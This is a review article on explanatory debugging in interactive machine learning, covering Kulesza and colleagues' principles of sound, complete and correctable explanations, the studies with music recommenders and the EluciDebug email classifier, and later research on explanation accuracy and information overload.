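# Intelligible and correctable machine learning: the design principles, and whether explanations must be faithful to the model

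## Where the principles came from and what they say

Explanatory debugging is an approach to machine learning software in which the program shows the reasons for its predictions and people correct the program by correcting those reasons. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Todd Kulesza and Margaret Burnett at Oregon State University, Simone Stumpf at City University London, and their colleagues developed the approach from 2009 onwards. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out its principles. The researchers wrote for end users, people who rely on such software without training in computer science.

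Their example is an engineer, Alice, whose email program sorts incoming messages into folders. She has a folder for her project group, one for the office sports pool and one for each colleague she often works with. A message from her colleague Bob should go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey, to the project folder if it concerns their current project, and otherwise to Bob's own folder. When the program misfiles a message, Alice can move it, which gives the program another example to learn from. But the move doesn't show why she made it. If she moves Bob's hockey message to the sports folder, the reason could equally be that it is from Bob or that it is about hockey. More examples would eventually show which, but collecting them could take weeks or months, and the hockey season may be over by then.

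Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, had described the same problem with spam filters, where users can tell the filter that it made a mistake but not why it was wrong. Nobody else can fix the filter for them, because the specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot inspect every user's copy, and only the user can judge whether her own mail is in the right place. The word "debugging" comes from this view of users as the ones who must fix the system. Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Fixing the program my computer learned*, treated whatever a machine learns from a person's behaviour as a program, which may need debugging like any other.

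### Classifiers, features and mental models

Alice's email program contains a classifier, which is software that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case folders. To train it, someone supplies messages that are already in the right folders, and an algorithm uses them to calculate how strongly each piece of evidence, called a feature, points to each folder. In email the features are mostly words, while in a music recommender they might be a song's tempo, energy and key. Training produces a model, which is a set of numbers and a rule for combining them. The model calculates the probability that a new message belongs to each class, and the classifier picks the most probable one, so a message with a 70% probability of being junk goes to the junk folder.

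The group's email prototypes used naive Bayes, a common algorithm for sorting text. For each folder, it uses the training messages to estimate how likely each word is to appear in a message filed there. It then multiplies the probabilities for the words in a new message, as if words occurred independently (hence "naive"), and accounts for how many messages each folder already holds.

A mental model, by contrast, is a person's inner picture of how a system works, which she uses to predict what the system will do. Someone who believes that a computer stores typed text only after she presses "save" can correctly predict that she will lose her work if she switches it off too early. Psychologists distinguish functional mental models, which are enough for using a thing, from structural ones, which include how and why it works. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because a person may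 be able to use a computer but have no idea what to do when it fails to start. Alice, similarly, can use her email program but doesn't know what to do when it goes wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes two approaches to making models understandable. One is to build a simple model that people can read directly, such as a point system short enough to memorise, or a model whose form lets people plot the effect of each feature separately. There is evidence that such models are as accurate as complex ones in some domains. The other approach is to keep the complex model unchanged and use a separate method to explain its decisions after it makes them. Such a post hoc method may, for instance, fit a simple approximation that holds only near one prediction.

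Many post hoc explanations rely on a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complex one and is shown to users in its place. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) made one for a music recommender that chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. (A decision tree is a branching series of tests on features, such as whether a song's tempo is above a certain value.) The researchers trained a single new tree to reproduce the 100 trees' predictions on the training songs, then explained that tree to some of the participants. The new tree was far easier to read than the original model, but the recommender had not used it to choose any of the songs.

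### From 2010 to 2015

The 2010 proposal rested on two studies. In the first, nine students of psychology and human-computer interaction received printed transcripts and were led to believe that a computer had labelled each passage with a code such as "Seeking Information". A researcher had actually done the labelling, and the team had then changed 30% of the labels at random. The students corrected the labels and explained their corrections in whatever form they liked. They talked mostly about words, punctuation and whole passages, and they cited the presence of something about three times as often as its absence. Later printouts gave reasons for each label, and the students came to describe the supposed program in more elaborate terms. Seven of the nine now thought that relationships between passages mattered, up from one. Several also mentioned probabilities, although they still expected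 the program to follow strict rules.

For the second study, Kulesza and colleagues built a working program, AutoCoder, and recruited 74 people to use it. Every version of the program displayed some reasons for its labels and accepted the user's own reasons. One version displayed nothing more, and the other three added more of the program's logic, more about its outputs (such as its confidence in each label), or both. The team then compared training the program on each person's relabelling alone with training it on that person's relabelling and explanations together. Among people whose version added only the output information, explanations improved the program's accuracy score by 18% on average over relabelling alone, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other three versions the explanations made no significant difference, and many of the users' changes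 did more harm than good. Many participants also rated the extra displays of logic as unhelpful.

This was mixed support at best. It showed that a classifier can learn more from a person's reasons than from their labels, but it gave little evidence that users want or need to see more of its logic.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, nevertheless came closer to full disclosure. Their prototype sorted email into five folders. Users could ask why a message would or would not go to a particular folder, and the answer included a row of bars, one for each word, whose positions showed the words' weights. Dragging a bar changed the weight, and the program immediately recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox. The prototype followed four design principles: users should be able to see and manipulate both the program's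 logic and its current state; explanations should not obscure or oversimplify the actual reasoning; the program should be explainable to end users; and it should adjust to their corrections.

Following these principles meant giving up explanations in the form of rules, which the group's earlier work had found people understood most easily. Naive Bayes does not work by rules, so the group explained it with words and weights instead. The explanations also showed that Naive Bayes counts the absence of a word as evidence, although users had found this hard to grasp.

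For corrections, the researchers had considered user co-training, an algorithm that blends the weight a user sets with the weight it has calculated. The blend can end up far from what the user asked for, and people in an earlier study were frustrated that the program seemed to "disobey" them. The researchers therefore modified naive Bayes to set each weight close to the user's value. Even then, changing the weight of one word among roughly 6,000 may have no noticeable effect on any prediction. In the accompanying study, 22 students worked in pairs, and the researchers looked for the difficulties people run into and did not try to measure how well the design performed.

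Both strict demands in the later list, that explanations be truthful and that corrections be heeded, had been made by 2011. They came largely from an analogy with ordinary debugging, where a programmer works on the actual source code, and from the complaints of earlier users. Evidence about the effects of truthful explanations came later, from two studies of music recommenders. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) linked improvements in people's mental models to more worthwhile corrections, and the 2013 study varied how truthful and complete the explanations were.

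### The list

The accepted manuscript of the 2015 paper contains seven principles. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, list eight, with "being iterative" at the head. The extra principle changes little, since the manuscript already includes the expectation that users will improve their mental models over many interactions. The fuller list of eight falls under two headings. The first four principles concern explainability, which means giving the user an accurate account of the reasons for each prediction:

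- *Be iterative.* Let users build up their understanding bit by bit, over repeated exchanges with the system.
- *Be sound.* Do not explain the model as if it were less complex than it is; whatever the explanation contains should be true of the system.
- *Be complete.* Do not leave out important information about the model, including what it can draw on and how its parts work together.
- *Do not overwhelm.* Keep the explanation comprehensible, for example by tying it to the particular message or song in front of the user.

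The other four concern correctability, which means letting the user explain corrections back to the system:

- *Be actionable.* Let users adjust the explanation itself to change what the system does.
- *Be reversible.* Make it easy to undo any change that turns out to be harmful.
- *Always honour user feedback.* A correction should change the system's later behaviour, and the system should not appear to disregard it.
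- *Show incremental changes.* After each correction, let users see what it altered in the system's reasoning, even if the effect is small.

Kulesza and colleagues' reasons for the correctability principles mostly concern people's willingness to take part. People ignore explanations when they see no benefit in attending to them, so an explanation that also lets them adjust the system is more likely to get their attention. Reversibility guards against the kind of harm that users' own changes did in the 2010 study, and it may also encourage people to experiment. To support honouring feedback, Kulesza and colleagues cited research by Yang and Newman on learning thermostats, which suggested that people stop giving feedback to a device that seems to disregard it. This argument holds whether or not a given correction is a good one. They conceded that honouring feedback is not always straightforward.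 A new correction may contradict an old one, and a relabelled message may pull the classifier in a different direction from an adjusted word.

Making explanations sound and complete can conflict with the advice not to overwhelm users. A designer can explain a neural network (a model with many interconnected numerical weights) as if it were a decision tree, but the explanation is then less sound because the tree is a different model. She can also explain a model with 10,000 features by showing only the ten that matter most for each prediction, which makes the explanation less complete. The authors asked only that explanations be as sound as practically possible, but they preferred to address the conflict by changing the model. A designer can choose a model that people can understand with little simplification, or reduce the number of features so that users don't have to search through thousands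 of words for the one to adjust. The authors' own prototype used naive Bayes with a reduced set of words, and they left open whether other kinds of model would suit the approach. Seven years later, Teso and colleagues considered the principles applicable to every method in their survey, which covers much more complex models, and found that no general method yet satisfied all the principles.

Kulesza and colleagues require both that explanations be true and that the system act on corrections. Either demand could be made alone, but they join the two because in explanatory debugging users make corrections in the explanation itself. If Alice sees that the word "Bob" counts heavily towards the sports folder, she lowers its weight in the display, and this helps her only if the display shows the weight that the classifier really uses. In 2011 Kulesza and colleagues had already warned that hiding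 part of the logic separates what users can see and edit from what produces the output. With a surrogate model, the separation is complete. A listener who corrected the single tree in the music study would have left the other 100 trees, and therefore the playlist, unchanged.

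## True statements and the whole truth: soundness and completeness

The single tree in the music study was an unsound explanation because it described a model that the recommender did not use. Kulesza and colleagues took the terms "sound" and "complete" from formal logic. A deductive system (a set of rules for deriving statements) is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. A system that derives nothing is sound but incomplete, while one that derives every statement, true or false, is complete but unsound.

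An explanation is sound to the extent that each statement in it is true of the system it describes. It is complete to the extent that it covers everything the system uses and does. The researchers summarized soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". In logic, a system is either sound or not, but explanations can be sound and complete to varying degrees.

A designer can lower soundness or completeness without lowering the other. The single tree would have been unsound even with every branch shown. A list of ten out of 10,000 features is incomplete but sound if its heading is "some of the words the program used". If the heading is "the words the program used", the list is also misleading, because it implies that the other 9,990 played no part.

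Kulesza and colleagues suggested in 2015 that designers check an explanation's soundness by comparing it with the model's mathematics, term by term. They suggested checking completeness by counting how many kinds of information from a list by Lim and Dey the explanation contains. The list includes the inputs a system can use, why it made a particular decision, how it works in general and how certain it is.

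### The 2013 music study

The study that introduced the terms soundness and completeness varied both properties. Kulesza and colleagues recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists, and a music recommender compiled a playlist of up to eight songs in two stages. First it searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched the participant's list, and picked 20 other artists that those users often played. Then 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of songs, predicted whether the participant would like each of those artists' 25 most popular songs. The songs with the most certain predictions went on the playlist.

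As the songs played, a researcher gave the participants paper sheets that explained the recommendations. The recommender worked in the same way for everyone, and only the sheets differed between the four groups:

| Group | People | Reasons shown for each song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
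| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | A sample of the actual 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | A one-feature tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a full list of the song features the recommender could use. The one-feature tree, called a decision stump, made a single feature, such as loudness, look like the only reason for choosing a song. The researchers considered the stump's explanations comparable to those in commercial products, such as a film service that justifies its suggestions by genre.

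After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it, and participants completed a questionnaire at the end. The team counted each person's correct statements about the recommender, such as that the artists came from similar listeners, and subtracted the incorrect ones, such as those naming a feature that the recommender didn't use. They then converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

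The group whose sheets were high in both soundness and completeness took three of the top four scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the high group's sheets to overload people and the medium ones to strike the best balance. In the final questionnaire, only people in the high group could correctly describe how the system selected songs. Nobody understood it perfectly, and the best score was 8.4.

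Completeness seemed to help people understand the recommender. People in the two groups with the most complete sheets named more of the features that it used (an average of 5.5 each, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not (4.6 against 6.3). The share of people who understood how the system chose artists also rose with completeness, but it fell as soundness rose. People with the high-soundness sheets often leafed back through the sheets for earlier songs, and they showed about twice as many signs of confusion, such as questions and expressions of doubt (7.0 per person, against 3.3 for everyone else). The researchers suspected that these sheets drew attention away from the other explanations.

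The three lowest trust ratings all came from the group that received the least sound sheets. One member couldn't understand why the program kept going back to loudness and never used energy. But the group could not tell exactly what was wrong, and it rated its explanations as incomplete although they were among the most complete in the study. Even so, it rated the sheets as well worth the effort, more than three times as favourably as the two groups with less complete explanations did.

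### What 17 people can show

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. They still considered a sound and complete explanation the best choice, but advised designers to reduce soundness and keep completeness if users find such an explanation not worth their attention.

The study is too small to support that ranking. With four or five people in a group, one unusual person can change the group's result considerably, and the researchers called the work qualitative. It can show that some people cope with a full and true explanation, that some notice when an explanation is too simple, and that some get stuck on a complicated one, but not how common these reactions are.

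The design also makes soundness and completeness hard to separate. Everyone with low-soundness sheets had highly complete ones, but half of the people with high-soundness sheets had the least complete ones, so comparing all the high-soundness participants with the low-soundness group also compares different levels of completeness. It is fairer to compare only the two groups with highly complete sheets. Of these, the high-soundness group had better overall scores, although the low-soundness group better understood how the system chose artists. The sheets themselves also mixed the two properties. The high-soundness sheets displayed only four of the 100 trees, and the one-feature tree both misdescribed the model and left out most of the features.

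In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues cited the same study to support the principle "be sound". They wrote that users did not trust the least sound explanations and so were less likely to pay attention to them. The study did find this distrust, but the loss of attention is a prediction, and it fits poorly with those users' view that the explanation sheets were worth the effort. In arguing for the principle, Kulesza and colleagues also left out the earlier advice to give up soundness first.

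The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different situations. The 2013 advice was for designers whose users would otherwise ignore the explanation, and nobody in that study corrected anything. In 2015, users were supposed to correct the system through its explanations, so the explanations had to be sound.

Other researchers have mostly remembered the ranking. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a widely read survey, reports that completeness proved more important than soundness. It also says, incorrectly, that the original researchers trained the recommender to give less correct recommendations. They simplified only the explanations.

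### Teaching people how a recommender works

"Be sound" also rests on the 2012 study, in which people could adjust a recommender. Kulesza and colleagues gave 62 people an internet radio program called AuPair to use over five days. Users could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music that fitted certain descriptions. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them were also taught for 15 minutes how the program worked, including how it used the words people write about artists to judge which are similar.

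In this study, "soundness" described people's mental models rather than an explanation. The researchers measured it with six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve a given aim, such as getting more music by artists like the Beatles. They weighted each answer by how many of the other options the person felt able to rule out.

People who had the extra lesson scored higher than those who had only the basic tutorial, both straight afterwards and five days later. They reported no more mental effort, and 22 of the 30 became more confident about using computers in general, compared with 16 of the 32 in the other group. Using the program for five days did not significantly improve the scores of people without the extra lesson, but their average confidence that they understood it rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

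It is less clear that the people with sounder mental models controlled the program better. The original results are weaker than the 2015 summary by Kulesza and colleagues, which said the study had found a linear correlation between the quality of a person's mental model and their ability to control the system. Neither the extra lesson nor a person's final score predicted how satisfied they were with their playlists. People whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in those answers.

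Among the people who had the extra lesson, those who improved more also made more adjustments. The other group showed no such link. Kulesza and colleagues took this as a sign that better understanding led to better control and not the other way round, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. No one in the study received a false explanation. One group received more true information than the other, so the results bear on completeness at least as much as on soundness.

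### Explanations that are partly wrong

A larger experiment has since varied the accuracy of explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A heatmap, a coloured overlay, marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly relied on. The line belonged to class A if that part contained a peak and to class B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line had similar but irrelevant peaks and valleys, so people needed the heatmap to find the right one.

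The researchers used a rule they had written themselves instead of a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would look like. They shifted the highlighted area sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that mattered, depending on the group. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without it, where guessing would get half of them right.

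| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did significantly worse than people with fully correct ones, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully from each other. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues think there may be a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which an explanation is of little use. Even fully correct heatmaps were not enough for everyone. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did no better than guessing. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 right.

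People were also poor at noticing when the heatmap was wrong. Of the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40% and 37% of the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps. In the music study, however, people distrusted the least sound explanations. One possible reason is that people have their own ideas about why they like a song, so an explanation that mentions only loudness looks wrong to them, whereas with the lines they had nothing to check the heatmap against.

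This test also changes soundness and completeness together. Shifting the highlighted area marks part of the line that the AI did not use, which lowers soundness, and leaves unmarked some of the part that it did use, which lowers completeness. The rule was also simple, and real explanation methods can go wrong in other ways. Still, errors of 30% brought people's performance close to guessing, and many of them did not realise it, which is a reason to doubt that designers can give up soundness without much harm.

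### Too much to take in

A designer need not show users everything at once. The principles include "Do not overwhelm" because people have limited time and attention, and later experiments have supported it. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built two kinds of explanation on the principles and tested them with 124 people. Both explained a game-playing program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards for its actions. One explanation was a map of where the program was "looking". The other used bars to show the rewards the program expected from each action, divided by type, such as damage to enemies.

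Some participants received one kind of explanation, some received both and some received neither. Only those with both described the program's workings significantly better than those with neither. But the group with both also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations predicted the program's next move worse than any other group. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports a similar result from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in which people simulated a model of housing prices less accurately when its explanation was longer.

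A short text is not always easier, though. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with notices about the use of AI. One-line notices took more visual attention than detailed ones, probably because they left readers wondering what the AI had done. The notices described AI's part in producing an article, not how a model decides, so this finding is only indirect evidence about explanations.

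*Better Together?* (2024) points to earlier research in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings raised people's measured understanding but made them think they understood less. Feeling lost is therefore not always a bad sign, because people who see more of a system may also see how much of it they had not understood. A designer who relies on users' own ratings could cut the explanation that users learned most from.

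### Detail in steps

One common response to the conflict is progressive disclosure, in which the system first shows a short explanation and gives more detail when the user asks for it. In principle, this keeps the whole explanation complete while making each part short enough to read. Kulesza and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2013, that users should be able to start from the reasons one song was recommended and move up to the general picture. Their participants rarely looked at the overview of the whole process, but half of those who did went on to describe the process correctly.

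*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) develops the idea more fully. The user decides when to ask for an explanation and how far to go, much as people in conversation explain themselves only when needed. A system that predicts risk, for example, could start with the score and a short explanation in plain language. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also recommends layers, based on interviews and observations. Some users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence, and experts described existing explanations as an overload of information, with dozens of plots shown at once. Both works propose designs, but neither recommendation is evidence that layers reduce the load.

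Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested this with 32 people. Their explanations described the data used to train an AI system, in summary or in detail, and with or without progressive disclosure, which reveals information in steps. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them and rated the system higher on trust, fairness and how well they understood it. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more. Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, instead reports that detail delivered in steps was about as easy to take in as a summary. The published paper's abstract contradicts this and is the more reliable source.

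The extra effort may not matter much. A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), reports that the average mental load was moderate even with the detailed explanations, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Anik and Bunt were more worried that people might overestimate their understanding of the system. They had tried to measure actual understanding by asking participants to assess the system's strengths and weaknesses, but participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Participants also overlooked parts of the detailed explanations. The study shows that people like detail and can tolerate it, but it doesn't show that detail helps them understand more.

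Giving out the truth in stages is also difficult because people draw conclusions from the first stage. In the 2013 study, every participant at some point thought the recommender had information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though they all had the full list of its inputs. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes explanations as "leaky" when people read more into them than they cover. In its interviews, giving people the appropriate explanation afterwards did not reliably change how they interpreted the original one. If that holds more widely, a short first explanation needs to include a plain statement of what it leaves out, because some users will never open the next layer and others will have made up their minds before they do.

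## The principles built and tested in an email classifier

Kulesza and colleagues tested the principles by building them into EluciDebug, a program that looks like an ordinary email program and sorts messages into folders by topic. They needed a classifier that could act on a correction immediately and was simple enough for people to understand a true and full explanation of it, so they chose multinomial naive Bayes, a version of naive Bayes that counts how many times each word occurs in a message. It ignores words that a message doesn't contain, so the display didn't have to present missing words as evidence, which the 2011 prototype had to do.

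### How the classifier calculates

Like other naive Bayes classifiers, this one multiplies a folder's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the new message, but it does so once for every time the word occurs. The word probabilities come from one formula:

probability of a word in a folder = (prior count of the word + actual count of the word) / (prior counts of all words + actual counts of all words)

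The actual count is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The prior count is the number of imaginary occurrences, usually one per word, that the algorithm adds to the actual count. Without the prior count, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have a probability of zero there, and multiplying by zero would rule out the folder whatever else the message contained. Kulesza and colleagues also used the prior count to incorporate users' corrections into the model.

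### What is on the screen

When a user selects a message, a panel explains why the program chose its folder. The top half is a word cloud of the words in the message that the classifier used. Each word has the colour of the folder in which it is more likely, and its size depends on how many times more likely it is there. In a message about ice hockey, "stanley" (from the Stanley Cup) is larger than "tiger" because it separates the two sports better. Below the cloud, a bar chart compares the sizes of the folders, and a last line combines both parts to give the program's certainty. Only the words and the folder sizes affect the prediction, so the panel is sound.

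To make the explanation more complete, a second panel lists every word the classifier uses, including those that don't occur in the selected message. A third panel shows how many messages contain a given word. It updates as the user types, so she can see whether a word is rare before adding it. The message list also has a column for the program's confidence in each prediction.

The group's 2011 prototype used thousands of words, and listing them all could easily overwhelm people. EluciDebug therefore starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders, according to a standard measure called information gain. In advance tests, the classifier did no better with 50 automatically chosen words than with ten.

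Users make corrections in the panel that lists all the words. Each word has a bar for each folder, and a black line on the bar marks the probability that the classifier calculated from the messages. Users can drag a bar up or down, remove a word or add a new one. They cannot edit the word cloud, because it contains only the words in one message. They can undo any number of changes. They can also tell the program which folder a message belongs in. These labelled messages join the training set, where old and new labels count equally.

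After each correction, green and red arrows mark the numbers that rose or fell, such as the confidence in a prediction, and pointing at an arrow shows the size of the change. A grey background marks messages whose predicted folder just changed.

### One correction in numbers

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each with a prior count of 1, and these words occur 40 times in total in each folder's training messages. "Puck" occurs once in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 1) / (10 + 40), or 2/50, in hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40), or 1/50, in baseball. The word is therefore twice as likely in hockey. If the folders are the same size and a new message contains "puck" but none of the other nine words, the classifier assigns a 67% probability that the message belongs in hockey.

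A user who knows the sport drags the hockey bar for "puck" upwards, and the program raises the prior count from 1 to 9. The probability of "puck" for hockey becomes (9 + 1) / (18 + 40), or 10/58, which is about 8.6 times its probability for baseball. The classifier now gives the message a 90% probability of being about hockey. The larger total also makes every other word in the hockey folder slightly less likely. A word that had occurred there five times drops from 12% to 10.3%.

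The difficulty comes later, as the user labels more messages. Suppose that all the actual counts grow tenfold:

| Situation | "Puck" in hockey | "Puck" in baseball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2/50 = 4.0% | 1/50 = 2.0% | 2 |
| After the correction | 10/58 = 17.2% | 1/50 = 2.0% | 8.6 |
| Ten times the mail, no correction | 11/410 = 2.7% | 1/410 = 0.2% | 11 |
| Ten times the mail, corrected prior fixed at 9 | 19/418 = 4.5% | 1/410 = 0.2% | 18.6 |
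| Ten times the mail, all priors scaled up | 100/580 = 17.2% | 10/500 = 2.0% | 8.6 |

If the prior stays at 9, the hockey probability falls from 17.2% to 4.5%. "Puck" is now even better evidence for hockey than before, because it has never appeared in the extra baseball mail. But most of that strength now comes from the mail, not from the user's correction. The correction at first made "puck" 4.3 times as likely in hockey messages as it would otherwise have been, but as she labelled more messages, that factor fell to 1.7.

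EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the prior counts whenever the user labels a message. It keeps each word's prior count, and the total of the prior counts, in proportion to the corresponding actual counts. In the example, the prior for "puck" rises to 90 and the hockey total to 180, which brings the probability back to 17.2%.

The rule works here because every count grew at the same rate. When counts grow at different rates, the two proportions generally cannot both stay fixed, and a word with no actual occurrences, such as "puck" in the baseball folder, has no proportion to preserve. If the baseball priors also grow tenfold, the ratio returns to 8.6, but if they all stay at 1, it rises to about 71. Even in a model this simple, a designer has to decide what a correction means before the program can apply it.

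Few later systems work this way. In the table of methods in Teso and colleagues' survey, EluciDebug is the only one in which users adjust the model's own parameters. The others mostly change the training data or the training process.

### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken no more than an introductory programming course. Forty used the full version of EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without the explanations or the word corrections, in which they could improve the classifier only by labelling messages. The messages came from old internet discussion groups about hockey and baseball, two sports that share words such as "player" and "team". The classifier had learned from only five messages about each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled.

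Everyone had a short tutorial that didn't cover how the program made its predictions, then three minutes to try it out on messages about other topics. After that, they had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The team scored the classifiers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there) and recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier places there). A low value of either pulls F1 down, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

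| Average per person | Explanations and word corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Messages viewed | 151 | 296 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Improvement in F1 per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1, recalculated with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Helpfulness rating, out of 6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

People with the full program used its controls heavily, adding 34.5 words on average, removing 8.2 and adjusting 18.3. An average of 7.4 of the removed words were among the original ten. They ended up with better classifiers than the label-only group in the same half hour and did not report a heavier workload. One person in the label-only group called the session "a long 30 minutes," and several asked for the kind of information that the others had.

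The improvement per action makes the difference look larger than it was. Dividing the total improvement by the number of actions favours people who do less, because a classifier that is already good has less room to improve. Actions also took longer with the full program, where people averaged 108 corrections and labels in 30 minutes, or about one every 17 seconds, while the label-only group labelled a message about every ten seconds. Kulesza and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, after equal numbers of actions, and the label-only group was never ahead.

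### When labels did better

The result reversed when the researchers later recalculated the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages instead of a short list. The label-only group scored 0.94 and the other group 0.87. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that labelling many messages may be the better way to train a classifier at first, if labelling is quick and there are enough messages.

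The recalculation, however, used only the labels and discarded all the word corrections, so it mainly compared 182 labels with 47 rather than one method with the other. The people with the full program reached 0.85 with their labels and word corrections together, but their labels alone gave 0.87 once the classifier could use every word. On average, then, their work on the words gained them no more than a longer word list would have.

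The list was kept short so that the explanation would be readable, and this limited the label-only group in particular. Their classifiers always used ten words, which the program chose again after each label. The other group added and removed words, and ended up with about 36 on average. The advance tests suggest that a longer list alone would not have helped much, but those tests did not use lists written by people. The experiment therefore shows that word corrections are valuable when a classifier must stay small enough to explain, or when there are few messages to learn from. The second condition applies to Alice, who has too few messages from Bob to teach the program the difference between hockey and work.

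Language models have since added a third way to build a personal classifier, by describing in words what it should catch. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people without programming experience to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. To provide a fair test, each person first labelled 100 comments according to their own taste. They then used three systems for up to 15 minutes each: one learned from labels, one followed keyword rules, and one was a language model that took written instructions.

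Written instructions generally produced better filters, and produced them faster, mostly because they caught more unwanted comments. Rules gave people more transparency and control, and labelling took the least mental effort. People found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't define it, and rules easiest when they wanted to block a particular topic. All three systems were hard to refine. With written instructions, performance often stopped improving within five minutes, and some people began writing instructions that looked like rules or pasting in comments the filter had misclassified. As with EluciDebug, the most transparent method was not the most accurate, and people wanted to combine methods.

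### What people had understood

After the main task, Kulesza and colleagues tested how well people understood the classifier. They gave each person three short messages about swimming and tennis and said that the software had learned from these alone. Participants then predicted how it would classify 12 new messages and said why. Only the reasons earned points, because people could have guessed the topics. A single factor determined each classification: an obvious word, a subtle word (one that happened to appear in the training messages but had no natural link to the topic), or the sizes of the folders.

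| Factor that decided the message | Maximum score | Explanations and word corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Folder sizes | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the reliable difference came from the subtle words. But during this test, only the people who had used the full program received a sheet like its panel of important words, so they could look up which words counted. Their high score shows that they could read the explanation and apply it to new messages, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they had a better mental model of the classifier.

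Folder size is a better test of what they had learned, and most people in both groups gave no correct answer about it. Throughout the task, the bar chart was on the screen directly below the word cloud, with text explaining its part in the prediction. Kulesza and colleagues suggested that the chart either was unclear or did not attract attention. Folder size may also have rarely decided a prediction during the task, which began with folders of equal size. In either case, most people did not learn half of what the explanation contained, even though it was sound and complete.

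The researchers also found that people who understood the classifier better tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They calculated it across all 77 people, and the group with the full program scored higher on both measures, so some correlation would appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

The larger limitation is that the experiment tested the principles only together. One group had truthful explanations, a full list of words and a way to correct them, and the other group had none of these. Nobody received a false or simplified explanation or made corrections that the program ignored. The results support combining the principles in this setting, but they cannot show that either soundness or honouring every correction was necessary.

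### Separating explanation from correction

Other experiments have varied some of the parts independently. In one that predates the list of principles, *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012) gave 267 people music recommendations based on what their Facebook friends liked. Some saw only the recommendations, and others also saw a diagram linking each one to their friends and their own favourites. Separately, some people could first adjust how much each favourite or each friend counted, and others could not.

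The diagram and the controls each made people feel that they understood the system better. People who felt this way also tended to feel more in control, think more highly of the recommendations and be more satisfied. The study supports including both explanation and correction, but it measured only whether people thought they understood the system.

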